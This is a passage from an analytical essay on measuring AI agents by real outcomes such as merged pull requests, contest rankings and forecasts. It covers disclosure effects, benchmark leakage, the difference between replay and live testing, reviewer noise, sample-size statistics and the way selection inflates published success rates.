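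Another weakness of comparing disclosed and silent agents is that maintainers can sometimes identify a silent agent by reading the commit, which may name Claude as a co-author. The 6.3-point difference is therefore between a prominent label and a less prominent one, and could understate the effect of knowing that AI wrote the code.

Given the experiments, a typical maintainer's reaction to the label probably doesn't explain most of the 8.4-point gap. But a few strict projects could have a large effect on the average. Suppose projects normally merge 85% of changes, and a tenth of disclosed agents' work goes to projects that refuse all of it. Even if every other project treated AI and human work alike, the average gap would be 8.5 points. An evaluator could remove this part of the gap by submitting only to projects whose rules allow AI work.

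### Rejections for being AI-made

Some maintainers reject work because AI wrote it, or because they think it did. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* sorted the reasons that maintainers gave for closing 1,779 pull requests or marking them as slop. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases. In another 117, the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and in nine they objected to AI on principle. Together, these make up at most about 15% of the total. Many of the other reasons, such as a pointless change (92) or a duplicate of another pull request (76), would apply equally to human work.

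Some projects ban generative AI entirely or forbid it in a first contribution, so a rejection for breaking those rules doesn't show whether the code was good. Others allow AI but require contributors to disclose it or to write the description themselves. An agent that doesn't meet those requirements has failed to follow instructions, and an evaluator might reasonably count that against it.

Rejections based on appearance are harder to interpret. Only 13.9% of the submitters had disclosed AI use at the start, so maintainers often relied on other signs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. Maintainers probably mistake some human work for AI output. In 4.1% of the slop cases, the submitter protested, sometimes saying they had not used AI.

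These counts don't measure how often maintainers refuse good AI work, because the study included only changes that somebody had already called slop. The cases come from 76 of the 10,000 projects searched, and two projects account for 42% of them. A project whose maintainers close AI work without marking it would not appear.

### Separating the label from the work

An experiment could separate the two by varying the code and the label independently. Let *A*(*c*, *l*) be the share of changes that reviewers accept when *c* wrote the code and the label names *l* as the author. The difference between ordinary human work and disclosed AI work then has two parts:

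*A*(human, human) − *A*(AI, AI) = [*A*(human, human) − *A*(AI, human)] + [*A*(AI, human) − *A*(AI, AI)]

Suppose reviewers accept 80% of human changes labelled as human, 74% of AI changes labelled as human and 70% of AI changes labelled as AI. The total gap is 10 points. The first bracket is the 6 points due to differences in the work, since both groups have a human label. The second is the remaining 4 points, which come from changing the label on the same AI work. A fourth group, human changes labelled as AI, would show whether the AI label lowers acceptance of human work by as much.

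Maintainers who agree to take part could review past changes in this way, knowing that some labels may be false. METR's study hid authorship from its reviewers, so it could have measured the label's effect by showing an author label on a random half of the patches. The label should describe the kind of AI use the evaluator cares about, since reviewers may react differently to work by an autonomous agent than to work by a person who had some AI help.

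Researchers could test the effect of follow-up by having a person answer the reviewer's questions for half of the changes and an agent answer for the rest, regardless of who wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues propose comparing an AI-authorship label alone with one accompanied by evidence the reviewer can check. If the evidence closed the gap in acceptance, reviewers were probably seeking assurance, not simply refusing AI work.

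A project could also agree to hide every contributor's name during the first reading. The reviewer would record a provisional verdict, and the review tool would then reveal the author before the final decision. Changes between the two verdicts would measure how the author's identity affects decisions with real consequences. The basic method has a precedent in a 2022 field experiment on anonymous code review by Murphy-Hill and colleagues. This approach would work less well in a small project, where reviewers may recognise the author from the task or style.

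Researchers could instead compare merge rates before and after projects begin to require disclosure, but a new rule may also change who contributes. Disclosure is also rare. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked for it in 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific projects. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of 2026 pull requests disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that mentioned AI use, so results from such data could largely reflect the habits of a few people.

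Hiding the AI's role on a live project would be a poor solution, even apart from the ethics of deceiving maintainers. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of AI policies in popular open-source projects require disclosure. Concealment would break those rules, and maintainers who discovered it could reject the work for that reason alone. Hiding the AI's role also would not guarantee a blind test, because maintainers guess at authorship.

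Hiding AI authorship would also change the review. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) says disclosure is mainly meant to help maintainers verify AI-generated work. One project asks contributors to say whether AI wrote all of the code, most of it or little of it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes another project's warning that, without disclosure, it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Maintainers would give a concealed AI change the checks they consider sufficient for human work, and might miss faults they would have caught if they had known. The merge rate would then overstate how often users who follow disclosure rules could expect their changes to be accepted. It would be better to disclose the AI's role, submit only to projects that allow AI contributions, and estimate the effect of disclosure separately with reviewers who have agreed to take part.

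## Replaying past outcomes versus submitting work live

An evaluator who submits AI work live has to decide whether to tell the people judging it that an AI produced it. The evaluator doesn't face this choice in a replay, because those people have already made their decision and the AI's work is only compared with the record.

| | Replay | Live submission |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The task, the rival entries and the recorded outcome | The venue's rules |
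| Still open | Only how the AI's work compares with the record | Whether people or rules accept the work |
| Repeatable | Yes, with any number of models and runs | No, because the task closes and the venue moves on |
| Waiting time | Usually hours or days | Moments for a captured flag, months or years for some forecasts |
| Who bears the cost | The evaluator | The evaluator, and the clients, maintainers, triage staff or rival contestants |

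*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AI system for machine learning contests cost an average of $32 in model fees for each of 75 old Kaggle competitions, or about $2,400 in total. At that price, a developer can repeat the test after every major change to an agent.

### When the answer is already out

A model can do well in a replay by remembering what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero.

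Trading agents do worse when they can't rely on memory. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested several on two periods with similar market conditions, one in 2021 and one in late 2024, after the models' training cutoff. All of them did worse in the later period. One system, TradingAgents, had a 56% drop in its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk.

Old code has the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows models from three companies reproducing merged fixes from the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem and its solution when given only the task's identification number.

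An agent with web access can also look up the answer. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 61 forecasting questions about events that had already happened. The models' scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100 when the researchers filtered out web content that revealed the answers or came from after the forecast date.

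Search engines' date filters let through information from after the cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 past questions and found such information throughout the results. One reason is that old pages change. Chai and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance page with an old date but a table of share prices that runs to the present. They therefore had an AI model read every result before the forecasting agent saw it.

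Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of asking a model, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so an evaluator in 2025 could know the answer only if she had already died. A model that knows all the questions have known answers can therefore infer that she died before turning 100. The paper recommends using only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the evaluation, whatever the outcome.

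Small timing errors can create the same kind of advantage. Wang tested a simple rule that buys shares after good company news and bets against them after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when the replay matched headlines to share prices by date, which let it trade at closing prices on news that came out after the close. It lost 0.067% per trade when the replay used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening.

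Wang's software looks for such leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and checking that the agent's inputs up to that day stay the same. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded, the software caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted. With days chosen at fixed points in the 2026 data, it missed every leak that lasted only one day.

### Standards that have moved

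A replay also applies the standards people used when they made the original decisions. For example, an agent that rediscovers a minor curl flaw could earn credit for what curl's maintainers would now call an ordinary bug.

Standards in contests usually rise over time. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), in *ALE-Bench*, note that people who keep working on an AtCoder Heuristic Contest problem after the contest often beat its best score. A score that would top the saved leaderboard may therefore be ordinary a few months later.

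An evaluator can measure some of this change by asking today's judges to reassess old decisions, as METR did with its golden baseline. This makes a replay more work, but a score against a standard that nobody uses any more poorly predicts what a live project would accept.

### Work that nobody judged at the time

The record covers only the work that people submitted. Suppose a membership program crashes whenever someone imports an empty file. A developer adds a check that stops the import and shows the message "This file is empty". The maintainer merges the fix and a test that imports an empty file and checks that the message appears.

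Two years later, an evaluator gives an AI the old version of the program and the bug report. The AI stops the crash differently, and with less code, by treating an empty file as a list with no members. The import now finishes normally and adds nobody.

No maintainer ever read this second fix, so it has no recorded outcome. The maintainer might have preferred it, or might have objected that users would think they had imported something. The evaluator must find a substitute grader:

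- Comparing the code with the merged fix would fail the AI simply for being different.
- Running the project's test would also fail it, because the message never appears.
- A language model or hired engineer could judge the fix, but this brings back the kind of grader that the outcome was supposed to replace.
- The original maintainer could review it, but would have no stake in a change that will never enter the project.

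Most of the score can depend on what is substituted for the maintainers' decision. Suppose an AI attempts 100 old bugs. Twenty of its fixes do the same thing as the merged ones, 70 work in a different way and 10 don't work. If maintainers would accept all of the first 20 and none of the last 10, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how many of the other 70 they would accept.

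A bug often has more than one working fix. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared four models' correct fixes with the merged ones and found at least two distinct solutions in 262 cases (77%). In 11% of cases, all four models' fixes differed from each other and from the merged fix.

Tests written for the merged fix can reject other working solutions. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the developer of the merged fix created. That name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests can check what it does.

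OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. In about 49 of them (35.5%), the tests required details of the merged fix that a correct solution did not need. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose difficult tasks to audit, but 49 is almost a tenth of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others were so loose that incomplete fixes could pass. Developers write tests for a pull request to check their own change, not to recognise every acceptable solution.

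Adding tests can reduce one of these errors while making the other worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its developers revised or removed their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to the merged fix. The remaining tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 AI fixes that had passed before. Some of those fixes were surely wrong, but the count depends on how reliably the new tests accept correct but unusual solutions.

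Researchers who study recommendation systems can test a new algorithm on past records, but only if the system chose what to show at random. A news site's records show whether a reader clicked the article on display, but not whether the same reader would have clicked another. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) therefore has the new algorithm pick an article for each recorded visit, and counts only the visits where its pick matches the article the reader saw. With 20 articles, about one visit in 20 counts. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) report in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that results from this method agreed well with live tests at Yahoo.

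The method doesn't work for code, because a programmer can write a fix in so many ways that an AI will rarely match the recorded one, and because developers don't choose at random which fix to submit.

Kaggle and AtCoder largely avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because a scoring program can assess an entry that nobody made at the time. When Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won its AtCoder contest in December 2025 with an unexpected method, the scoring program could rank its entry like any other. Missing outcomes affect merges, bounties and payments most, because these depend on people's decisions about particular pieces of work.

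### What live submission gives up

In a live submission, nobody knows the outcome in advance, but the evaluator can't run the same test again. Wang notes that LiveTradeBench, a live trading test, covered 50 days that no later model can trade live. Repeating a test matters because luck has a large effect on the results. In Wang's replays, changing only the random seed changed the same model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

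It is also difficult to compare models fairly when one model's submission changes the next model's task. If a maintainer merges the first model's fix, the next model can't be tested on that bug in the live project. If two models report the same security flaw, the second report is a duplicate. An evaluator can randomly assign different bugs to the models, but then needs enough bugs for differences in difficulty to average out.

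Live results are often public too. AtCoder displays the full contest history of ALE-Agent's account, including its weaker results. A company that wants to find an unreleased model's faults may prefer to do so privately, but it can't legitimately enter under a false identity. Imajuku and colleagues note that AtCoder's rules forbid AI developers from taking part covertly.

A live submission can also affect the contest, project or market it enters. ALE-Agent, which entered AtCoder's December contest with special permission, took first place in the provisional standings after two hours, so its human rivals knew what score they had to beat. curl changed its rules for submitting reports partly because of the volume of AI-assisted ones. Large trades move prices, an effect that a replay can only estimate. Wang's simulation adds a cost that grows with the size of each order and limits orders to 1%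 of a share's daily trading volume.

### Contest agents tested both ways

CoMind is a group of AI agents that read what other Kaggle entrants have published, propose new ideas and test several in parallel. To test this approach on past competitions, Li and colleagues built MLE-Live, which supplements MLE-bench's 75 competitions with 12,951 discussions and 15,733 pieces of shared code from before the competitions' deadlines. With o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, CoMind reached a medal-level score in 27 of the 75 competitions (36%).

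The researchers also submitted CoMind's predictions to eight Kaggle competitions that were still open. The last column applies Kaggle's usual medal thresholds, though Kaggle doesn't award medals in every competition.

| Competition | CoMind's rank | Teams | Medal by Kaggle's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
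| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |

CoMind was in a medal position in all eight live contests, so its live results look far better than its replay results. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with a 36% chance of a medal in each contest, it would win medals in all eight about once in 3,500 tries.

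However, the live and replayed tests had different conditions. The live results were standings in unfinished competitions, so other teams could still overtake CoMind. Li and colleagues also chose which competitions to enter. In the replay, they restricted CoMind's use of public datasets because some might contain the test answers, and seven of the old competitions had no shared code for it to learn from.

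CoMind also did better live when measured by percentile. It ranked above 92.6% of teams on average in the live competitions, but above only 66.8% in a replay of 20 of the easier past competitions. That replay allowed five hours per competition, compared with 24 in the main test. The results show that CoMind could compete on new problems, but no competition appeared in both the live and replay tests, so we can't tell whether its replay score was accurate.

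The CTFusion hacking experiment found the opposite gap, with agents solving a smaller share of live challenges than of old ones. Replaying old tasks can therefore overstate or understate how well an agent does live, depending on what the agent remembers, what it is allowed to use and how hard the new tasks are.

ALE-Agent's replayed and live results were closer. ALE-Bench replays 40 past AtCoder Heuristic contests with AtCoder's data and scoring programs. It converts each rank into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500, adjusted for the strength of the other entrants. ALE-Agent averaged 1,879 on ten past problems. A version still in development then scored 1,915 and placed 154th in a live contest.

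This agreement is encouraging but comes from only one live contest. ALE-Agent's replay average also combines 2,285 on short contests with 1,474 on long ones, so a single score near that average could be a coincidence. In the next contest, on 18 May 2025, the agent placed 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

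Later live results are harder to compare with the replay because the agent changed. The replay used Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost about $100 per problem. The version that won in December used two newer models and cost about $1,300 for one contest.

### Forecasts and trades tested both ways

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. It tested three models on US stock rankings, market reactions to events and companies' future financial results. It compared their scores on events that had already happened, but after the models' training cutoffs, with their scores on events that were still undecided when the models made their forecasts. Each set covered one week.

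| What the agent could find on the web | Average gap between replay and live scores |
|---|---|
| Anything a search returned | 0.120 |
| Only pages dated before the forecast | 0.062 |
| The same, after an AI model removed leaked information | 0.029 |

The final gap of 0.029 is small for scores with a maximum of 1, and the strictest filter gave the smallest gap in all nine combinations of model and task. But a gap of that size can still matter when two models have similar scores. On market reactions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.581 live and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.593, a difference of 0.012. The replay ranked these two correctly, but an average-sized error could have reversed their order.

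In the same study, scores were higher on events from before the training cutoff than on later events in 25 of 27 comparisons. For the financial results of Chinese companies, the difference was between 0.35 and 0.45. Some of this difference may be because the earlier years were easier to predict, but it is more than ten times the gap that remained between filtered replays and live forecasts in the US.

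Chai and colleagues compared their filtered replay with a week of live results on FutureX, a benchmark of questions about future events. The correlation was 0.92 across 11 points, but those points came from only five methods, and repeated runs of a method shared the same live score. The result is good evidence that the replay can separate strong methods from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank methods of similar strength.

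These pairs all involve mechanical scoring or events with a clear outcome, so they don't show that replays of code review, bounty reports or client payments would match live decisions as closely. In those replays, a substitute grader has to judge much more because the real outcomes are missing.

### Designs in between

An evaluator can test whether a model solves problems it hasn't memorised by using tasks from after the model's training cutoff. The results are available immediately, and several models can attempt the same tasks. But the usable period shrinks as models get newer. Wang's 2026 data runs from January to mid-November, all of it after Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff but less than half of it after Claude Haiku 5.5's. Liu and colleagues used older models so that they could test them all on the same period. The evaluator must still filter the agent's web access, and solutions that differ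 from those originally submitted still have no recorded outcome.

Constantly refreshed benchmarks are better for ranking the systems available now. FutureX publishes new questions every week, so leaked answers soon lose their value. But some weeks are harder than others, and Chai and colleagues advise against comparing raw scores across weeks. Their system placed 4th, 2nd, 1st and 6th in four successive weeks. FutureX also calculates a steadier overall rating from eight weeks of results. A refreshed benchmark can't easily show how much models have improved since last year, unless it keeps testing an older model.

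When an AI's code differs from the merged fix, evaluators can put it in a private copy of the project and ask the real maintainers to review it, as METR did. This tests whether the code meets the project's standards without changing the live project, and reviewers can compare several models' fixes for the same bug. However, the method takes a lot of skilled work.

Sealed answers work well for predictions, because the evaluator can record each model's answer before the event and score it afterwards. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) did this with six models for all 104 matches of a football tournament, over 39 days. No model could have seen the results, and all six predicted the same matches. But the test covered only one tournament, and a model released later might already know the results if it took the same test.

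Waiting for the event can take a long time, so *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also compared some forecasts with the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This gives an immediate score but rewards agreement with the market. A forecaster more accurate than the market would score worse than one that matched it, much as a strong model scores worse when a weaker grader marks its work.

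Evaluators could also have an AI write a fix for an open bug, then seal it until the maintainers merge their own. The AI couldn't have learned the merged fix in training, but someone would still have to judge the AI's fix if it was different.

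## How much one outcome tells: noise and sample size

Replays and live submissions both rely on decisions that might have gone the other way. In METR's study, for example, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many outcomes to collect and what their average measures.

### A model of acceptance

Suppose that a share *q* of a system's work deserves acceptance. Deciders accept good work with probability *a* and bad work with probability *b*. The evaluator then observes an acceptance rate of

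*p* = *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)

and can recover the share of good work by solving for *q*:

*q* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Zhou's formula for a grader's reported score has the same form with different letters. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the solution to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

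METR's adjustment is the special case where *b* = 0, meaning maintainers never accept bad work. With *a* = 0.68 and *p* = 0.34, it gives *q* = 50%. If maintainers also accept a tenth of bad work, *q* falls to (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.68 − 0.1), or 41%. METR did not measure *b*, but it is unlikely to be zero in real projects, since some of the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues tested did not work.

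If half of a system's work is good, the same numbers imply that an acceptance raises the chance that a particular piece is good from 50% to 87%, and a rejection lowers it to 26%.

The correction works badly when deciders can barely tell good work from bad. With *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0.1, a 3-point error in the observed rate shifts the estimate of *q* by about 5 points. If *b* were 0.5, the same error would shift it by 17 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can widen sharply in such cases.

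An evaluator also has to estimate *a* and *b*, usually from a sample of work whose quality is already clear. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty from this sample. Evaluators most need outcome anchors when nobody can reliably judge the work, but that is also when such a sample is hardest to assemble.

### How many submissions a comparison needs

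Suppose that 60% of one system's work is good and 70% of another's. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With these choices, each system needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

submissions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. If deciders made no mistakes, *n* would be about 350.

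If deciders err as described above, the acceptance rates become 44.8% and 50.6%. The gap between them is only *a* − *b*, or 0.58, times the true gap, so detecting it takes roughly three times as many submissions.

| Share of good work in the two systems | Submissions per system, no errors | Submissions per system, *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 290 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 1,160 |
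| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 4,640 |

These figures assume that the systems work on different tasks. In a replay, both systems can attempt the same tasks, which usually reduces the number needed because an unusually hard task then counts against both.

### Results that cluster

The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent, but pull requests to the same project often share a maintainer, a set of rules and a backlog. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones in the same 280 projects. The share of variation in rejection that lay between projects rather than within them (the intraclass correlation) was 0.27 for agents' pull requests and 0.13 for people's.

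Russo measured this on a scale of underlying tendency to reject. A sample-size calculation needs a yes-or-no scale, on which the figures would be nearer 0.2 for agents and 0.1 for humans if projects accept about two-thirds of the work. With *m* submissions per project and an intraclass correlation of *r*, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If an agent sends ten pull requests to each of 35 projects, the factor is 2.8, so the 350 results carry about as much information as 125 independent ones. The same number of human pull requests would carry about as much as 184 independent ones.

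Researchers can allow for clustering in their analysis. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives each project its own baseline chance of merging a pull request, and Russo calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole projects. METR resampled individual patches, even though the gap it found between test results and maintainers' decisions ranged from 18 to 43 points across three projects. If we treat those projects as a sample of projects in general and weight them equally, the average gap has a standard error of about 7.6 points, compared with the 2.7 that METR reports. The gap is clear in all three projects, but its size in other projects is much less certain.

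Contest results cluster too. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview earned medals in 16.9% of its runs on MLE-bench. If every run had had the same chance, eight attempts at a competition would have earned at least one medal 77% of the time, but the actual figure was 34.1%. Both results would fit a 50% chance of a medal in about a third of the competitions and no chance in the rest. In that case, the medal rate on a new set of 75 competitions would have a standard error of nearly 3 points. The published standard error of 1.1 points covers only repeated runs on the same set.

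### A few large payments

Totals in dollars can depend on very few outcomes. Suppose a test has 99 jobs at $200 and one at $32,000, the price of SWE-Lancer's most expensive task. The large job carries 62% of the money. If success doesn't depend on price, the share of money earned is as uncertain as a success rate based on

(Σ*pᵢ*)² / Σ*pᵢ*²

equally priced jobs, where *pᵢ* is the price of job *i*. Here that comes to 2.6 jobs, although the test has 100.

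Waiting times have the same problem. Russo found that waits varied more between projects for agents' pull requests than for people's. On a log scale, the variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). In raw hours, a few very long waits dominated, and the interval ran from 0.83 to 3.75.

Logarithms suit waiting times but would distort income, because a $32,000 payment is worth 160 payments of $200. It would be better to report the number of completed jobs beside the total and show how the total changes without the largest job.

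### Decisions still pending

Acceptances and rejections can take different lengths of time. Suppose projects will eventually merge 60 of an agent's 100 pull requests and reject 40. If every merge takes a day and every rejection a month, an evaluator who counts after a week will find 60 merges and no rejections, which is a 100% acceptance rate among decided pull requests.

Comparisons go wrong when one group has had longer to resolve. Russo's records of agents' pull requests ended on 30 July 2025, but the human outcomes dated from June 2026. Applying the July cutoff to both groups reclassified 8.1% of the resolved human pull requests as open and raised the ratio from 1.39 to 1.76. As with vulnerability reports that await a fix, the remedy is to give every submission the same waiting period. The evaluator should also report how many remain undecided at the end.

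### Papers reviewed twice

The best measurements of noise in expert decisions come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that has twice sent about a tenth of its papers to two separate committees. In the first experiment, in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence chose 170 of 1,678 submissions, divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review those papers independently (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%.

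Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, without telling the committees (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Rejections were more stable, since the other committee accepted only 14.9% of rejected papers.

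Many of these disagreements were close calls. In a follow-up survey, committee members called the paper borderline in 48% of responses. Beygelzimer and colleagues used notes made at the time of the decision to count some near misses as agreement, which lowered the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But in 24 cases, each committee was unanimous and they reached opposite decisions.

The acceptance model can turn these results into error rates. The two committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the papers, and both accepted the same 99 of the 882. If 22.7% is also the share that deserved acceptance, and the committees made their errors independently, then *a* is 0.68 and *b* is 0.09. These values are nearly the same as those in the example above, so error rates of that size are realistic for expert reviewers.

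However, repeated decisions alone can't establish these values. If the committees never accepted a bad paper, the same results would imply that 46% of papers deserved acceptance and that each committee rejected half of those papers. Reviewing work twice shows how consistent the decisions are, but not which ones were right.

These two experiments are still the only direct measurements of their kind, according to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026). Huang used public scores from another machine learning conference, ICLR, to simulate second committees, and estimated that 20–25% of decisions from 2017 to 2025 would have changed, with no robust trend over time. The method probably understates disagreement, since it gave 21.9% for four reviewers, compared with 26.6% in the 2021 experiment excluding withdrawn papers.

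No comparable experiment exists for live merge decisions. A single maintainer may be less consistent than a committee of reviewers, but a maintainer can run the code, which should settle some disagreements.

### Kaggle's public and private rankings

Kaggle's public and private leaderboards show how much a mechanically scored result depends on the test data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two across 120 competitions and found that the scores usually matched closely. Most of the exceptions had small test sets or public and private data that differed in kind. One public test set had only 90 examples, which gives an entry with 80% accuracy a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Another competition had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample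 was much smaller.

Small changes in score can reorder entries that are close together. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) examined the top ten entries in an image competition with a private test set of about 15,000 images, and found considerable uncertainty about rank from fourth place down. The paper may overstate this uncertainty if it treats each score separately, because all the entries were tested on the same images and so share some of the random variation in their scores.

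*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that an entry's private score typically differs from its public one by 5–10% of the range of public scores. The difference was far larger in some competitions. One competition, to classify brain tumours from scans, had only about 310 samples, and its scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random entries. In M5, a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because June sales had risen in earlier years. That pattern did not hold in June 2016, and some teams that had avoided the adjustment rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

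### Disagreement in vulnerability triage

It is unknown how often two triage teams would disagree about the same bug bounty report, and *Narratives Mislead* (2026) notes that no benchmark records this. In one example from the paper, Huntr, a bug bounty platform, scored a flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 3.5.

There is better evidence about severity ratings. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 professional users of CVSS, the standard severity scale, to rate common types of flaw. They answered parts of it inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. If each person rated four flaws, as planned, and every rating was equally likely to change, independently of the others, the chance of changing any given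 rating was about one in four.

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found 259 pairs of nearly identical HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 59.9% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25.5%. In the rest, the reporters' reputations were tied. These figures don't measure how often triage teams disagree, because the researchers kept only pairs with different outcomes.

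They are also weak evidence of favouritism. In one pair, two companies each received a report that an attacker could load their website invisibly inside another page. One fixed the flaw, while the other took no action because the page allowed no sensitive changes. Both decisions may have been right. Reporters with high reputations may also choose better targets, and their reputations are high partly because companies accepted their reports.

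### What averaging removes

Averaging many outcomes reduces random error. Quadrupling the number of independent submissions halves the standard error, whether the error comes from a tired reviewer or an unlucky choice of test data. An evaluator who runs a review panel could also get several opinions on each submission. If three reviewers vote and their errors are independent, *a* rises from 0.68 to 0.76 and *b* falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Telling 60% from 70% then takes about 730 submissions per system instead of 1,160, but about 2,200 reviews instead of 1,160. If reviewers' time is the main constraint, it is better to have them review new submissions.

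Averaging doesn't remove errors that deciders share. If half of a system's work is good and deciders err as above, the acceptance rate will settle at 39% no matter how many submissions the evaluator makes. If a thousand M5 teams had all applied the same multiplier, their average forecast would still have been too high.

Bias matters less when it affects all systems equally. The acceptance rate rises with *q* as long as *a* is greater than *b*, so a large enough sample will still rank the systems correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the people deciding treat the systems differently. Suppose 70% of system X's work is good and 60% of system Y's, but reviewers distrust X's account and accept only 55% of its good work, compared with 68% of Y's. If they accept a tenth of the bad work from each, the acceptance rates will be 41.5% for X and 44.8% for Y. Y would then rank above X, and more submissions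 would make the evaluator more confident in that wrong order.

To correct this, the evaluator needs separate estimates of *a* and *b* for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that using one calibration sample for several models assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Reviewers who have agreed to take part could test that assumption by assessing work of known quality from both systems, presented as it normally appears.

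## Selection effects and gaming

Even perfect estimates of how deciders treat good and bad work describe only the work that reaches them. People choose the tasks and discard some of the results before a decider sees anything, then choose which outcomes to publish. These choices can make a modest system look excellent without anyone lying.

### From possible task to published number

Suppose a marketplace lists 1,000 jobs, and an agent could do 300 of them well enough for the client to pay. The table follows these jobs through four filters, using invented numbers.

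| Stage | Jobs left | Jobs the agent does well | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the marketplace | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Jobs simple enough for the test | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Jobs the operator gives the agent | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Results the operator submits | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Results the company publishes | 35 | 33 | 94% |

Every rate in the last column is true, but a reader who saw only the 94% could not work back to the 30%.

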